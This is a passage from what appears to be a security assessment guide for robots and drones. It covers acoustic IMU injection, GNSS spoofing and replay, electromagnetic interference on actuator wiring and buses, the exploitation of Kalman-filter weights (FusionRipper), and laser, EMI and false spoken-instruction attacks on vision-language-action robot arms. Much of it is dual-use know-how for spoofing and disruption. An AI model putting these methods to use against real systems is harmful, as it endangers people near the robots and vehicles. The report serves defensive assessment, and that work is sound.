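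The evidence for legged robots is mostly indirect. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) cites the drone experiments when it lists threats to humanoids. It also describes a small research humanoid that fell when software delays disrupted its balance loop, which runs 1,000 times a second. Sound played no part in that fall, but the case suggests that a legged robot can fall quickly when its balance control fails. Since one of Tu's self-balancing robots also fell over, an assessor should give sound a higher consequence score for a legged robot than for a four-wheeled one.

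### Protecting the IMU

Acoustic isolation helps, but an attacker can compensate for it. Son's team placed paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam barriers between a speaker and a gyroscope. The false signal fell to about 24%, 16% and 60% of its original strength on the three axes, with little difference between materials. A reduction to 24% is about 12 decibels, which an attacker could offset by moving to a quarter of the original distance. Son's team also cites a reduction of 120 decibels for foam 2.5 centimetres thick, but the reductions they measured were far smaller. Enclosing the sensor can also make the circuit board overheat.

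Choosing a less sensitive sensor may be more effective. Trippel and colleagues found no effect on three of five automotive accelerometers from one manufacturer, and false readings of at most 0.15 g on the other two. The worst model in the study gave false readings of up to 7.9 g. Most of the unaffected sensors were physically larger.

Changing when the sensor takes its samples can defeat aliasing. One method adds a random delay to each sample, so that the false readings vary around the true value, and then averages several samples. Another averages two samples taken half a vibration period apart, which is 100 microseconds for a resonance at 5,000 Hz. The false signal has opposite signs in the two samples and cancels, while the robot's real acceleration hardly changes in that time. However, if the attacker can still excite the mass at 5,500 Hz, about 16% of the false signal remains.

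Neither method stops an attack that uses clipping, because clipping produces the same offset in every sample. Both also require software that controls the exact sampling times, which the team had with analogue sensors. Many digital sensors set their own sampling times, so an operator can't add these defences to them with a software update.

A spare IMU of the same model adds little protection against sound. Two samples of the same accelerometer model behaved alike in Trippel's tests, and all 12 gyroscopes of one type in Son's tests resonated in the same narrow band. A single tone could therefore disturb both sensors at once. If the two sensors resonate at different frequencies, the robot can detect that their readings disagree, but it needs a third source, such as its wheel speeds, to tell which one is wrong.

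### How a receiver calculates its position

Each GNSS satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which its signal left. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Because its own inexpensive clock is slightly wrong, the result is called a pseudorange:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b.

Here x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the position of satellite i, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. The formula leaves out smaller errors, such as delays in the atmosphere. The receiver must solve for three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

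A spoofer changes a receiver's calculated position by delaying some signals relative to others. If every signal arrives one microsecond late, every pseudorange grows by 300 metres, but the receiver computes the change as a clock error and the calculated position stays the same. If only one signal arrives 100 nanoseconds late, its pseudorange grows by 30 metres and the calculated position shifts.

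Civil satellite signals are easy to imitate because their codes and message formats are public, which allows any manufacturer to build a receiver. Most carry nothing that proves their origin. They travel some 20,000 kilometres and arrive with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so a weak transmitter nearby can overpower them.

Jamming requires only noise in the right frequency band. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a Hong Kong show where jamming brought down 46 drones and caused about HK$1 million in damage. In March 2025, the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly warned that jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation were increasing.

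Individual incidents of GPS jamming can be hard to confirm. The European Commission said that jamming had affected an aircraft carrying its president to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 replied that the aircraft's transponder had reported good GPS signal quality throughout the flight. A robot's operator can avoid this uncertainty by saving the receiver's raw measurements as well as its calculated positions.

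### Abrupt and gradual takeover

In an abrupt takeover, which KAIST System Security Lab calls hard spoofing, the attacker overpowers or jams the real signals until the receiver loses them and locks on to false ones. The position or clock often jumps, and the interruption may trigger a safe mode. The lab notes that one attack on consumer drones combined hard spoofing with a way around their safe mode. An assessor should therefore test both whether the robot detects that it has lost its position and what it does afterwards.

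A gradual takeover, or soft spoofing, avoids the interruption. The attacker first sends false signals that closely match the real ones in timing and frequency, which requires a good estimate of the receiver's position and motion. The attacker then raises the power of the false signals until the receiver follows them, and slowly changes their timing. In 2013, a University of Texas team used this method on a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The crew steered the yacht off course while correcting what looked like ordinary drift, and no alarm was triggered.

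A spoofer who moved the delivery robot's calculated position sideways by 0.3 metres a second would create a two-metre error in under seven seconds. That could put the robot in the road if it relied on GNSS to stay on the pavement. Ordinary GNSS errors can be just as large, so the robot should use its cameras and LiDAR to stay on the pavement instead. The more realistic danger is a wrong turn or a delivery to the wrong place, particularly if the fused estimate relies mainly on GNSS. Kim and colleagues' first spoofing attempt failed partly because motion data contradicted the false position, but a slow drift would contradict that data less.

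### Directional antennas and signal authentication

Real satellite signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. An antenna with several elements can use this difference to detect the spoofer or reduce its sensitivity in the spoofer's direction. A four-element antenna can block up to three separate sources. The same method works against jamming. However, the antenna takes up space, and buildings can reflect interference from several directions. A fixed antenna that favours signals from above gives a knee-high robot little protection, because a person standing beside it can hold a transmitter above it.

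Galileo, the European satellite system, authenticates its navigation messages through a free service called OSNMA. Each satellite sends its data with a short tag calculated from a secret key, and reveals the key about half a minute later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to an official sequence and then uses it to check the tag. A forger can't calculate a valid tag because the key is still secret when the tag arrives. But the receiver must know the approximate time, because an attacker who could set its clock back far enough could forge messages with keys that are already public.

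The European Union declared OSNMA operational in July 2025. It works only with receivers that support it, and it doesn't authenticate GPS signals. A robot that accepts unauthenticated GPS positions whenever Galileo is unavailable therefore remains vulnerable to GPS spoofing.

OSNMA can't prevent jamming, and it gives only limited protection against replay, in which an attacker records real signals and broadcasts them again. The replayed messages and tags are authentic, but they arrive late. The receiver uses arrival times to calculate its distance from each satellite, and the tags don't protect those times. If an attacker replays signals recorded by a single antenna, the robot calculates that antenna's position, plus a clock error. An attacker who delays each satellite's signal separately can choose the position the robot calculates.

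Comparing the positions of several robots with one another won't reveal a spoofer that shifts them all by the same amount, because the distances between the robots don't change. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness in drone swarms and proposes defences that use absolute anchors. For delivery robots, a landmark at a known position could serve as an anchor.

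### Signs to look for

An assessor can test the IMU by playing tones to a stationary robot with its wheels off the ground, while everyone nearby wears hearing protection. Finding no resonance doesn't prove the sensor is safe. Son's team detected no resonance in five gyroscopes whose datasheets listed resonant frequencies, possibly because the steps between test tones were too large. For GNSS, the assessor should feed test signals through a cable or work in a shielded room, because broadcasting them outdoors is illegal in most countries and could mislead other users.

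| What appears | Possible attack | Ordinary cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary gyroscope shows steady turning or a slow swing | sound at resonance | temperature change or nearby machinery |
| The gyroscope and wheels give different turning rates | false gyroscope bias | wheel slip |
| The receiver's clock error jumps | abrupt takeover or replay | the receiver's own clock correction |
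| The GNSS position moves while the wheels are still | gradual takeover | reflections from buildings |
| Every satellite signal disappears while radio noise rises | jamming | faulty electronics on the robot |

Comparing gyroscope and wheel-speed readings can reveal a false gyroscope signal even when the robot responds to it. Suppose the false signal adds 5 degrees a second and the robot turns the other way to cancel it. The gyroscope then reads zero, but the wheel speeds show a turn of 5 degrees a second. If the left and right wheels are half a metre apart, their speeds differ by about 4.4 centimetres a second. The robot must also act on the disagreement. In an attack scenario in *HEMA* (2025), a platform for experimenting with motion-sensor attacks, the wheel-speed readings contradict the IMU, but the vehicle still moves erratically because it has no effective countermeasure.

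Wheel measurements can reveal false satellite positions in the same way, unless the attacker also falsifies the motion data. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that redundancy checks fail when an attacker makes all the inputs agree, and that vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference can hide an attack or cause false alarms. The assessor should therefore record normal trips over kerbs, on wet ground and between tall buildings before deciding how much disagreement between sensors should make the robot stop.

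## Assessing actuators, joint sensors and internal wiring

A robot that senses its surroundings and plans correctly can still move wrongly if interference changes a command on the way to the motor. Interference can also corrupt the robot's internal readings, including the wheel speeds that help expose false gyroscope and satellite data.

### From command to wheel

The onboard computer sets a speed for each wheel and sends it to a drive, the circuit that switches battery current into the motor. It sends the speed either as a digital message on a bus (a set of wires that several parts share) or, on the delivery robot, as the width of a pulse. An encoder on the motor shaft counts small steps of rotation and sends the count to the computer, which uses it to correct the next command. The joints of a robot arm work the same way, with angles instead of speeds.

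Many small servos expect a pulse of 1 to 2 milliseconds, repeated every 20 milliseconds. A typical servo turns to the angle

θ = 90° × (t − 1.5),

where t is the pulse width in milliseconds. A 2-millisecond pulse therefore means 45 degrees. If interference pulls the voltage down 1.5 milliseconds after the pulse starts, the servo treats the dip as the end of the pulse and moves to 0 degrees. The early servo attack that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe worked this way, and Dayanıklı (2021), in *Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Cyber–Physical Systems*, reports a 45-degree error from it.

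An attacker can also add pulses, because the wire is idle for at least 18 of every 20 milliseconds. Some servos accept pulses that arrive far more often than normal. If false pulses of 1.8 milliseconds far outnumber the real ones, such a servo turns to 27 degrees whatever the computer commands. Nothing in a pulse identifies its sender. The computer may detect the wrong movement, but its correction has to travel along the same wire, where the false pulses can override it too.

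### Blocking is easier than control

In *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators* (2022), Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues could block every actuator they tested but could control only some manufacturers' servos. Dayanıklı's dissertation reports that interference fed directly into the wire stopped all seven servo models from obeying commands. The attacker could choose the angle on five of them, though for one the interference had to be timed precisely relative to the real pulses.

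Interference sent through the air had a very short range. A 20-watt transmitter blocked a model aircraft's servos from up to 50 centimetres away and controlled them from up to 25 centimetres. The range depended heavily on the antenna's orientation. Injecting a false command takes several volts on the wire, whereas a few tenths of a volt can disturb an analogue sensor. In simulation, controlling the servos from one metre took 611 watts even with a larger antenna, and blocking them from two metres took 532 watts.

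Dayanıklı also tested both attacks in flight. In one flight, blocking the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, for 2.4 seconds left them stuck at 32 degrees, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed. In the other, the attacker forced the ailerons to the opposite side for 1.7 seconds. The aircraft rolled fully and lost about 10 metres of height before the autopilot recovered. The aircraft carried the transmitter, with the antenna 15 centimetres from the fuselage, so the flights show what happens once interference reaches the wire but don't demonstrate a remote attack.

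The results for motor drives are closer to the delivery robot's case. All three tested drives stopped their motors under interference, and none accepted a false speed. None restarted afterwards, because they needed a start-up sequence that nobody had sent. Stopping may still be dangerous if only one side stops. If the delivery robot's left wheels locked while its right wheels, half a metre away, kept moving at 1.5 metres a second, it would swing left at up to 170 degrees a second. An assessor should therefore cut the signal to each motor in turn and check that the others stop too.

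These ranges support the very low feasibility rating for motor interference in the ranking of threats to the robot. *Attacking Electric Motors for Fun and Profit* lists further consequences of attacks on motors, including worn parts, reduced torque and fire, but many of the attacks it describes go through software or a network. The paper is therefore more useful as a list of possible harms than as evidence about radio interference.

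### Interference between the sensor and the controller

A drone's flight controller reads its IMU over a few short wires or circuit-board tracks, which carry a 1 as a high voltage and a 0 as a low voltage. Interference that pushes the voltage across a threshold flips a bit, and the same interference on the separate clock wire makes the controller read the data at the wrong moments. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) used this effect to corrupt every reading from the IMU at once.

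The interference entered mainly through the controller board. Wrapping the sensor and its wires in aluminium foil didn't help, but covering part of the board did. The most effective frequency depended on the board and hardly changed when the team fitted a different IMU. Adding a second IMU with a different resonance helps against acoustic attacks, but it therefore adds little protection against this interference if both sensors connect to the same board.

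The team attacked a self-built drone hovering in a frame that let it rotate but not fall. From 2.4 metres away, the interference made its rotors stop or spin erratically, and the drone flipped over. The team tested the fall only in a simulator, where a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground in 1.07 seconds. A dropped object would take the same time, so the rotors were providing almost no useful lift.

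The power needed varied greatly between boards. A tenth of a watt corrupted the self-built drone's readings from 84 centimetres, but one commercial board needed 100 watts at half a metre. Jang and colleagues extrapolated that an attack from 100 metres would need about 3 kilowatts for a hobby board, and 148 and 311 kilowatts for two commercial ones, but nobody tested that distance. *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, the team's account of its attempts at remote tests, explains that such strong transmissions are legal only in a shielded chamber, where one drone couldn't hover without GPS and another needed at least 15 metres of height. The work demonstrates disruption at a few metres but doesn't show that an attacker can steer a drone this way.

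An attacker at very close range can make precise changes to digital data. In another of Dayanıklı's experiments, a probe detected when data was passing through a serial cable by picking up the cable's magnetic field, and a magnetic source then overwrote the data. The attack produced the chosen bits more than 98% of the time.

In *CONFUSENSE*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues show that a single valid message on a drone's internal bus can switch a motion sensor into a power-saving mode or slow down its measurements. Messages on these buses usually carry no proof of who sent them. The sensor keeps its new settings after the attacker has gone, so one message may be enough. In the experiments, drones strayed more than 30 metres off course or crashed. The work first appeared as *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024).

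The most deceptive outcome is a reading frozen at its last value. If the delivery robot's gyroscope freezes during a slight left turn, the robot keeps steering right to cancel a turn that has already ended. The frozen value is plausible and the message that caused it is valid, so the detectors that Erba and colleagues tested missed the attack. Two simple software checks should help. One regularly reads back the sensor's settings, and the other rejects a long run of identical readings, because noise makes a working gyroscope's output vary slightly.

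The attacker still has to reach the bus, either through a malicious component fitted before delivery or through interference strong enough to forge a message. For most robots, fitting the component means compromising the supply chain, and forging a message by interference requires equipment very close to the wiring.

### Wheel-speed sensors and encoders

Many wheel-speed sensors and encoders detect the changing magnetic field of a toothed ring or a small magnet as it turns. Another magnetic field can hide some of these changes or add false ones. Suppose the delivery robot's encoder gives 1,000 counts per turn and each turn moves the robot half a metre. At 1.5 metres a second, it should give 3,000 counts a second. If interference hides one count in five, the computer calculates a speed of 1.2 metres a second and speeds the motors up until the reading returns to 1.5. The robot is then moving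 at almost 1.9 metres a second, which increases its stopping distance from 1.5 metres to 2.1.

The evidence for magnetic attacks comes from other machines. Dayanıklı cites an earlier electromagnetic attack on the magnetic speed sensors of a car's anti-lock brakes, and Jang and colleagues list one on a Hall sensor, a magnetic field detector that many brushless motors use to track their rotation. A simple magnet probably has a short range, because its field falls to about an eighth when the distance doubles. An assessor can raise the robot, move a magnet around each wheel and record the distance at which the sensor's count changes.

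An optical encoder, which counts flashes of light through a slotted disc, doesn't respond to a magnet, although its cable can pick up interference. An assessor can also check the encoder's reading against the voltage the spinning motor generates, which rises with the motor's speed.

### Touch, force and brakes

A gripper uses force sensors to avoid crushing what it holds. If a sensor reports half the true force, a gripper told to apply 2 newtons will apply 4. Feng and colleagues warn that tampering with tactile sensors could cause a robot to crush objects or injure people, and note that signals can leak between neighbouring cells in some sensor arrays. They describe no demonstrated attack on a robot's force or tactile sensor, so this risk is an inference.

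According to Xiao and colleagues, researchers have created false touches on touchscreens with interference, including through a power cable, and have changed a pressure sensor's reading with a laser. These attacks make it reasonable to infer that flexible sensors with thin, unshielded membranes are vulnerable too. Xiao and colleagues consider this likely but present it as a direction for research.

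The argument that brakes and joint locks can be attacked also rests on analogy. Feng and colleagues note that a device spliced into a servo's communication line can alter its commands, and reason that the same method could release an electronically controlled joint lock while an arm is holding a heavy load. An assessor should take this possibility seriously where people work beneath the arm, but can't assign it a measured range or success rate.

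### What movement gives away

Motor commands also leave traces outside the robot. In the serial-cable experiment, a nearby probe could detect when data passed through the cable. Dayanıklı expects the pulses that control servos to be harder to follow, because their magnetic traces are weak and those of several motors overlap. Neither the experiment nor this prediction shows that an eavesdropper can work out a robot's task.

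A motor's sound changes with its speed and load, so a recording could in principle reveal when a robot starts, turns or lifts something. This hardly matters for a delivery robot that anyone can watch, but it could matter for factory robots doing confidential work behind a wall. The factory's operator could record several tasks from outside and test whether a listener or a classifier can tell them apart.

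### Protecting the wiring

Differential signalling sends each value as the voltage difference between two wires. If the wires carry +1 and −1 volts and interference adds 3 volts to both, the wires then carry 4 and 2 volts, and the difference is still 2. Twisting the wires together helps expose them to the same interference. The method needs extra wires and circuits, and it fails when the interference differs between the wires or exceeds the receiver's range.

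Metal shielding raises the power an attacker needs, but even a small cable hole can weaken the shielding considerably. A sealed metal cover also traps heat, blocks the robot's own radio links and disturbs its compass. Filters such as ferrite beads, which damp fast signals, are lighter. In Dayanıklı's tests, ferrite beads protected motor drives against higher-frequency interference at the voltages tested. They can't remove interference that changes as slowly as the command pulses.

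Optical fibre avoids the problem along the cable because it carries light instead of current. Dayanıklı's own transmitter received its commands through fibre during the flights, and the link kept working beside the antenna. Each fibre needs a converter at both ends, so fibre makes most sense for the few commands that could cause a crash.

A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, lets the receiver discard corrupted data. A 16-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in 65,536, or roughly one a minute if interference scrambles 1,000 messages a second. Checksums don't stop an attacker who can calculate the right one for a false message. Blocking such messages requires cryptographic authentication, which many small sensors don't support. Neither method restores the lost data, so a ground robot has to stop when messages keep failing, and a drone needs another way to stay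 in the air.

Monitors near the motor can detect changes that the computer's record of its own commands would miss. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) describes a general method designed to work however powerful the attacker's transmitter is, and demonstrates it on two systems. *ConFIDe* checks for altered pulses on drones. *Secured UAV Navigation* describes a monitor at the motor drives that checks the pulses for signs of sensor attacks, but its best algorithm was right only 75.87% of the time, which is too unreliable to trigger a stop without further evidence.

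### Limits and stops that don't depend on the main computer

None of the protections for wiring can stop a harmful command that results from false sensor data. If a spoofed LiDAR hides an obstacle, a perfectly protected cable will still deliver the command to drive into it. Speed and torque limits inside the drive still apply, provided the main computer can't change them. A drive limited to 1.6 metres a second won't exceed that speed, even if it receives a false command for 3 metres a second.

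The drive's limits also depend on sensors. If the speed limit uses the encoder that misses one count in five, the robot can reach 2 metres a second before the limit acts. Torque limits usually rely on a current sensor, and Dayanıklı used interference to falsify the readings of such a sensor in an electric-car charger, which then supplied far too much current. That result is a good reason to add a fuse or a second current measurement, although the experiment didn't involve a motor drive.

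| Protection | Main cost or weakness | Effect when false sensor data deceives the main computer |
|---|---|---|
| Differential wiring | extra wires and circuits | none; delivers the wrong command intact |
| Shielding and filters | heat, weight, blocked radio, gaps | none |
| Optical fibre | converters at both ends | none |
| Checksums and authentication | lost messages, processing, key storage | none; the wrong command is valid |
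| Independent speed and torque limits | lower performance, need for trustworthy sensors | still limit speed and force |
| Directly wired emergency stop | false stops, unsuitable in flight | still stops the robot |

Feng and colleagues argue that stopping functions should keep working even if an attacker controls the main computer, and warn that software and wireless links in the stopping chain can also be attacked. On the delivery robot, a button and a bumper switch could directly cut power to the motors and to spring-loaded brakes, which engage when they lose power. An arm needs brakes that hold its load if it loses power. A drone can't use this kind of stop in the air because it would fall.

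To test the emergency stop, the assessor can make the main computer keep commanding full speed on closed ground, press the button, and measure how far the robot travels. Repeating the test with the computer's network connection and the encoder unplugged shows whether the stop depends on either.

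## Tracing a false reading through to the robot's movement

A false reading changes how a robot moves only if it gets through the software between the sensor and the wheels. Feedback control, sensor fusion and learned perception can each suppress its effect or, under some conditions, amplify it.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller repeatedly compares a reading with a target and corrects the difference. False readings that quickly change direction have little effect, because they largely cancel out before the robot's body can respond. For example, the false 3 Hz gyroscope swing changed the delivery robot's heading by half a degree, but an equally strong swing at 30 Hz would change it by only a twentieth of a degree. According to Xiao and colleagues, drone flight controllers withstand most false oscillations faster than about 5 Hz.

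A steady false reading is more dangerous because the controller corrects an error that doesn't exist and so creates a real one. Suppose the delivery robot's gyroscope falsely reports a turn of 1 degree a second, and the robot steers the other way to cancel it. Its heading error grows in proportion to time, but its sideways error grows with the square of time:

y ≈ ½ · v · b · t²,

where v is the speed and b is the false turning rate in radians a second. At 1.5 metres a second, the robot is 0.3 metres off course after 5 seconds and 1.3 metres off after 10, unless another sensor corrects it.

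### How fusion weighs a false reading

Most robots estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which first predicts the position from motion data and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. In one dimension, a prediction x and a measurement z give

x_new = x + K(z − x), with K = P/(P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, both in square metres here. A larger variance means more uncertainty. The gain K is the weight given to the measurement.

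Many filters also discard outliers. A common test rejects a measurement if (z − x)²/(P + R) is greater than 3.841, a limit that genuine readings exceed about 5% of the time. PX4, the drone control program, has a similar check. As *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explains, PX4 ignores a reading whose test ratio is above 1, and a long run of ignored readings can indicate spoofing.

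Suppose an attacker falsifies a GNSS reading with R = 1. The effect depends heavily on how uncertain the prediction is.

| | Uncertain prediction, P = 9 | Confident prediction, P = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the false reading, K | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Shift caused by a 2-metre false offset | 1.8 m | 0.4 m |
| Largest offset that passes the outlier test | 6.2 m | 2.2 m |
| Largest shift from one reading | 5.6 m | 0.44 m |

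Greater uncertainty increases the weight of the false reading and lets a larger offset pass the test. Together, these effects make the largest shift an attacker can cause almost 13 times as large.

Another sensor can still correct most of this error. After the 1.8-metre shift, the prediction's variance is 0.9. A correct LiDAR position with a variance of 0.04 would receive a weight of 0.96 and reduce the error to 8 centimetres. If the LiDAR position had a variance of 9, perhaps because the robot was crossing an empty square with few landmarks, its weight would be only 0.09 and the error would fall only to 1.6 metres.

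### When satellite positioning takes over

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested how far false GPS positions could shift the position estimate from Apollo's fusion software, which combined GPS, LiDAR and IMU data. They searched for the most damaging sequence of GPS offsets in each ten-second stretch of driving. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, even the best attack moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres, partly because five LiDAR corrections arrived between GPS readings. In 76% of the stretches from a recorded drive, the deviation stayed below the roughly 90 centimetres needed for the car to leave a local road.

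In 14% of the recorded stretches, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. This happened mainly because the filter's estimate and the LiDAR position were uncertain, so the filter gave GPS more weight. The error then grew until the filter rejected correct LiDAR positions as outliers. Suppose the estimate is 3 metres wrong but has a variance of only 0.25. A correct LiDAR position with a variance of 0.04 then scores 3²/0.29 = 31 on the outlier test, so the filter discards the reading that could have corrected the estimate.

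An attacker can't measure the filter's uncertainty directly. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker therefore follows the car and applies a small, steady offset until the car drifts within its lane, which suggests that the filter has become vulnerable, then increases the offset rapidly. The team tested the attack from many starting points in six recorded drives. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91% moved it far enough to put the car in the opposite lane. With settings learned from other drives, the average success rates were about 84% and 81%, respectively.

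Timing was essential. On Apollo's own recording, the steady and growing offsets together took the estimate off the road in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the steady offset alone and 10% for the growing offset alone.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the false offset. If the estimate shifts to the right, the car steers left to return to what it calculates as the centre of the lane. When Shen and colleagues added this steering response to the recorded data, the success rates hardly changed. In two simulations with the complete driving system, the car hit a road barrier in one and a stop sign in the other. The team didn't attack a real car. Apollo relied entirely on its position estimate to stay in its lane, so a system that checks lane markings with a camera might detect the attack.

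Newer attacks try to make the false positions harder to reject. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used an additional motion sensor to track the vehicle's movement, then generated false positions to match. In their experiments, they injected these positions into a Kalman filter without being detected. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false track can evade such filters entirely if it fits both the vehicle's movement and the road network. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites an analysis in which spoofing was more effective when vehicles were accelerating or cruising fast, with 82% success at forcing vehicles off the road.

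Attackers can also target the LiDAR that should correct a false GNSS position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports nearly 100% success at corrupting the position estimates of three programs that locate a robot from its LiDAR scans. The data came from a robot-like rig with a VLP-16, an older LiDAR that gives attackers unusually precise control. No robot used the corrupted estimates to steer, so the result doesn't show how a robot would move once its localisation had failed.

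To find similar weaknesses in the delivery robot, an assessor can record P, R and K for every sensor during normal trips. The best places to test spoofing are those where one sensor's weight stays high and the others' stay low.

### How long an obstacle must stay hidden

For obstacle detections, the effect of a false reading depends on how the robot combines its sensors. If the robot brakes when either its camera or its LiDAR detects an obstacle, hiding the obstacle from the LiDAR alone won't cause a collision, but a false obstacle in either sensor will stop the robot. If both sensors must agree, a false obstacle in one sensor has no effect, but hiding a real one from either sensor is enough to cause a collision. The first rule is usually safer for a slow ground robot because an unnecessary stop does little harm.

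If an attack does hide an obstacle from the fused result, its duration matters. A robot's stopping distance is

s = v·t + v²/(2a),

where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the delivery robot needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres. The 1.5 metres in the LiDAR assessment allowed half a second to react.

Suppose the robot would normally detect a bin 10 metres away and stop well before it. An attack that starts at that distance must hide the bin while the robot travels the next 8.8 metres, which takes 5.9 seconds, or 59 LiDAR scans. If each scan had an independent 90% chance of missing the bin, all 59 would miss it only 0.2% of the time. At 99% per scan, the chance would rise to 55%.

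The attack becomes much easier if the robot waits until the bin is 2 metres away before braking and forgets objects as soon as they disappear. The attacker then has to hide the bin for about half a second, or five scans. If each scan had a 90% chance of missing the bin, the attack would succeed 59% of the time. If the software remembered a vanished object for one second, the attacker would have to start about 1.5 metres earlier.

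A late detection still reduces the damage. If the bin reappears 0.8 metres ahead, the robot has 0.35 metres left to brake after it reacts, and it hits the bin at about 1.1 metres a second.

### Which paths researchers have tested on vehicles

Zhang, Luo and colleagues represent each vehicle attack as a graph that runs from the physical signal to the final movement. They label each error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how consistently it lasts across frames, and how large it is. They also give each link the conditions under which an error passes along it.

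| Attack | Conditions for it to spread | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| False object in LiDAR data | LiDAR dominates fusion; the object appears close and persists | braking |
| Object hidden from LiDAR | LiDAR dominates fusion; the object stays hidden | collision |
| False radar object | the vehicle detects objects by radar alone | braking, stalling or changing lanes |
| False satellite position | GNSS dominates fusion | wrong route or leaving the road |
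| Sound at the IMU | the IMU dominates fusion in a vulnerable situation | collision |
| Laser that disrupts traffic-light recognition | the vehicle is approaching a traffic light | breaking a traffic rule |

Researchers have tried few of these attacks on fused sensors, so the fusion conditions remain largely untested. Simplified test software can also exaggerate an attack's effect. For example, researchers attacked a neural network that predicts other vehicles' paths, but Apollo uses that network only when the other vehicle is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. Apollo doesn't predict movement for a parked car at all, which would block one published attack.

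Software later in the pipeline can also enlarge an error. Placing a false object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult, but a false vehicle farther away might cause the same hard braking if the prediction software expects that vehicle to cut in front of the car. The attacker would have to keep the false vehicle moving smoothly over many frames.

Zhang and colleagues identified 12 overlooked attacks of this kind and tried three on recorded driving data. In one, switching another car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the software discard that car's track and lose its predicted path. In another, delaying LiDAR data by one second caused the system to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, a position error of less than one metre led to a false prediction that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The experiments introduced these errors directly into the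 software, so they showed how the errors spread through it but did not test the physical attack or the car's response.

Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. An assessor can use such a graph to list what an attack needs, but not to calculate the attack's probability.

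### Learned perception

A neural network can often recognise an object despite noise or missing data. It may reject a crude injected signal, as when speaker verification rejects a command played by ultrasound. But an attacker can try variations of a signal and observe the results to search for one that exploits the network's weaknesses, even without access to its internal calculations.

The vehicle survey excludes systems in which one network handles every step from images to actions. *Phantom Menace* (Lu et al., AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) tests that design on robot arms. In a method they call "Real-Sim-Real", Lu and colleagues recorded the effects of some attacks on real sensors and modelled others from published experiments. They then added these effects to simulated camera images and spoken instructions, and used the results to choose settings for attacks on a real arm.

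The six camera attacks were laser blinding, projected images, coloured stripes from a flickering laser, coloured stripes from EMI, image truncation from EMI, and blur from ultrasound at the image stabiliser. The two microphone attacks drowned out the user's instruction or added a false one. The team tested four VLA models in the Libero simulator on four sets of tasks, each varying the objects' positions, the objects themselves, the goal, or the number of steps. The real arm had two cameras and a microphone, and each model first trained on an hour of demonstrations of picking up and placing a block.

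Each cell below gives the average success rate over the four simulated task sets, then the number of successes in ten real trials. The simulated camera attacks are at their strongest setting.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5 | 97%; 8 | 94%; 10 | 86%; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 | 48%; 0 | 53%; 0 | 61%; 0 |
| Light projection | 39%; 0 | 93%; 1 | 91%; 1 | 84%; 0 |
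| Laser colour stripes | 6%; 0 | 83%; 0 | 76%; 3 | 78%; 0 |
| EMI colour stripes | 46%; 0 | 96%; 0 | 93%; 6 | 84%; 0 |
| EMI truncation | 2%; 0 | 66%; 0 | 76%; 0 | 76%; 0 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 0%; 0 | 45%; 0 | 61%; 1 | 68%; 0 |
| Drowned-out instruction | 0%; 0 | 62%; 7 | 18%; 0 | 38%; 3 |
| False instruction | 47%; 3 | 2%; 0 | 78%; 9 | 86%; 9 |

Lu and colleagues found every model vulnerable both in simulation and in real tests, and they conclude that the two sets of results agree strongly. But the simulation greatly underestimated several camera attacks. Under light projection, for example, pi0 had a 91% success rate in simulation but succeeded only once in ten attempts on the real arm. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the real task and training data were different. Even so, a high score in simulation is poor evidence that a real robot will withstand the same attack.

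The microphone results also show that completing a task doesn't prove that a robot followed its instruction. With the instruction drowned out, OpenVLA-OFT still completed between 61% and 98% of the tasks in the three sets where the scene revealed what to do, but only 10% in the set where the same scene could have several goals. Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have memorised links between scenes, instructions and actions, which would help explain why the false instruction affected them less.

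### When each action changes the next view

Suppose a blurred image makes a robot arm move one centimetre too far left as it reaches for a block. The camera on its gripper then shows the block farther to the right, and perhaps partly out of view. The model chooses its next action from this picture. It may correct the error by moving the arm back, but if the picture is unlike anything in its training data, the next action may be worse.

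A simple model shows the difference. Let e be the position error, g the factor by which each cycle multiplies the existing error, and δ the new error that the attack adds:

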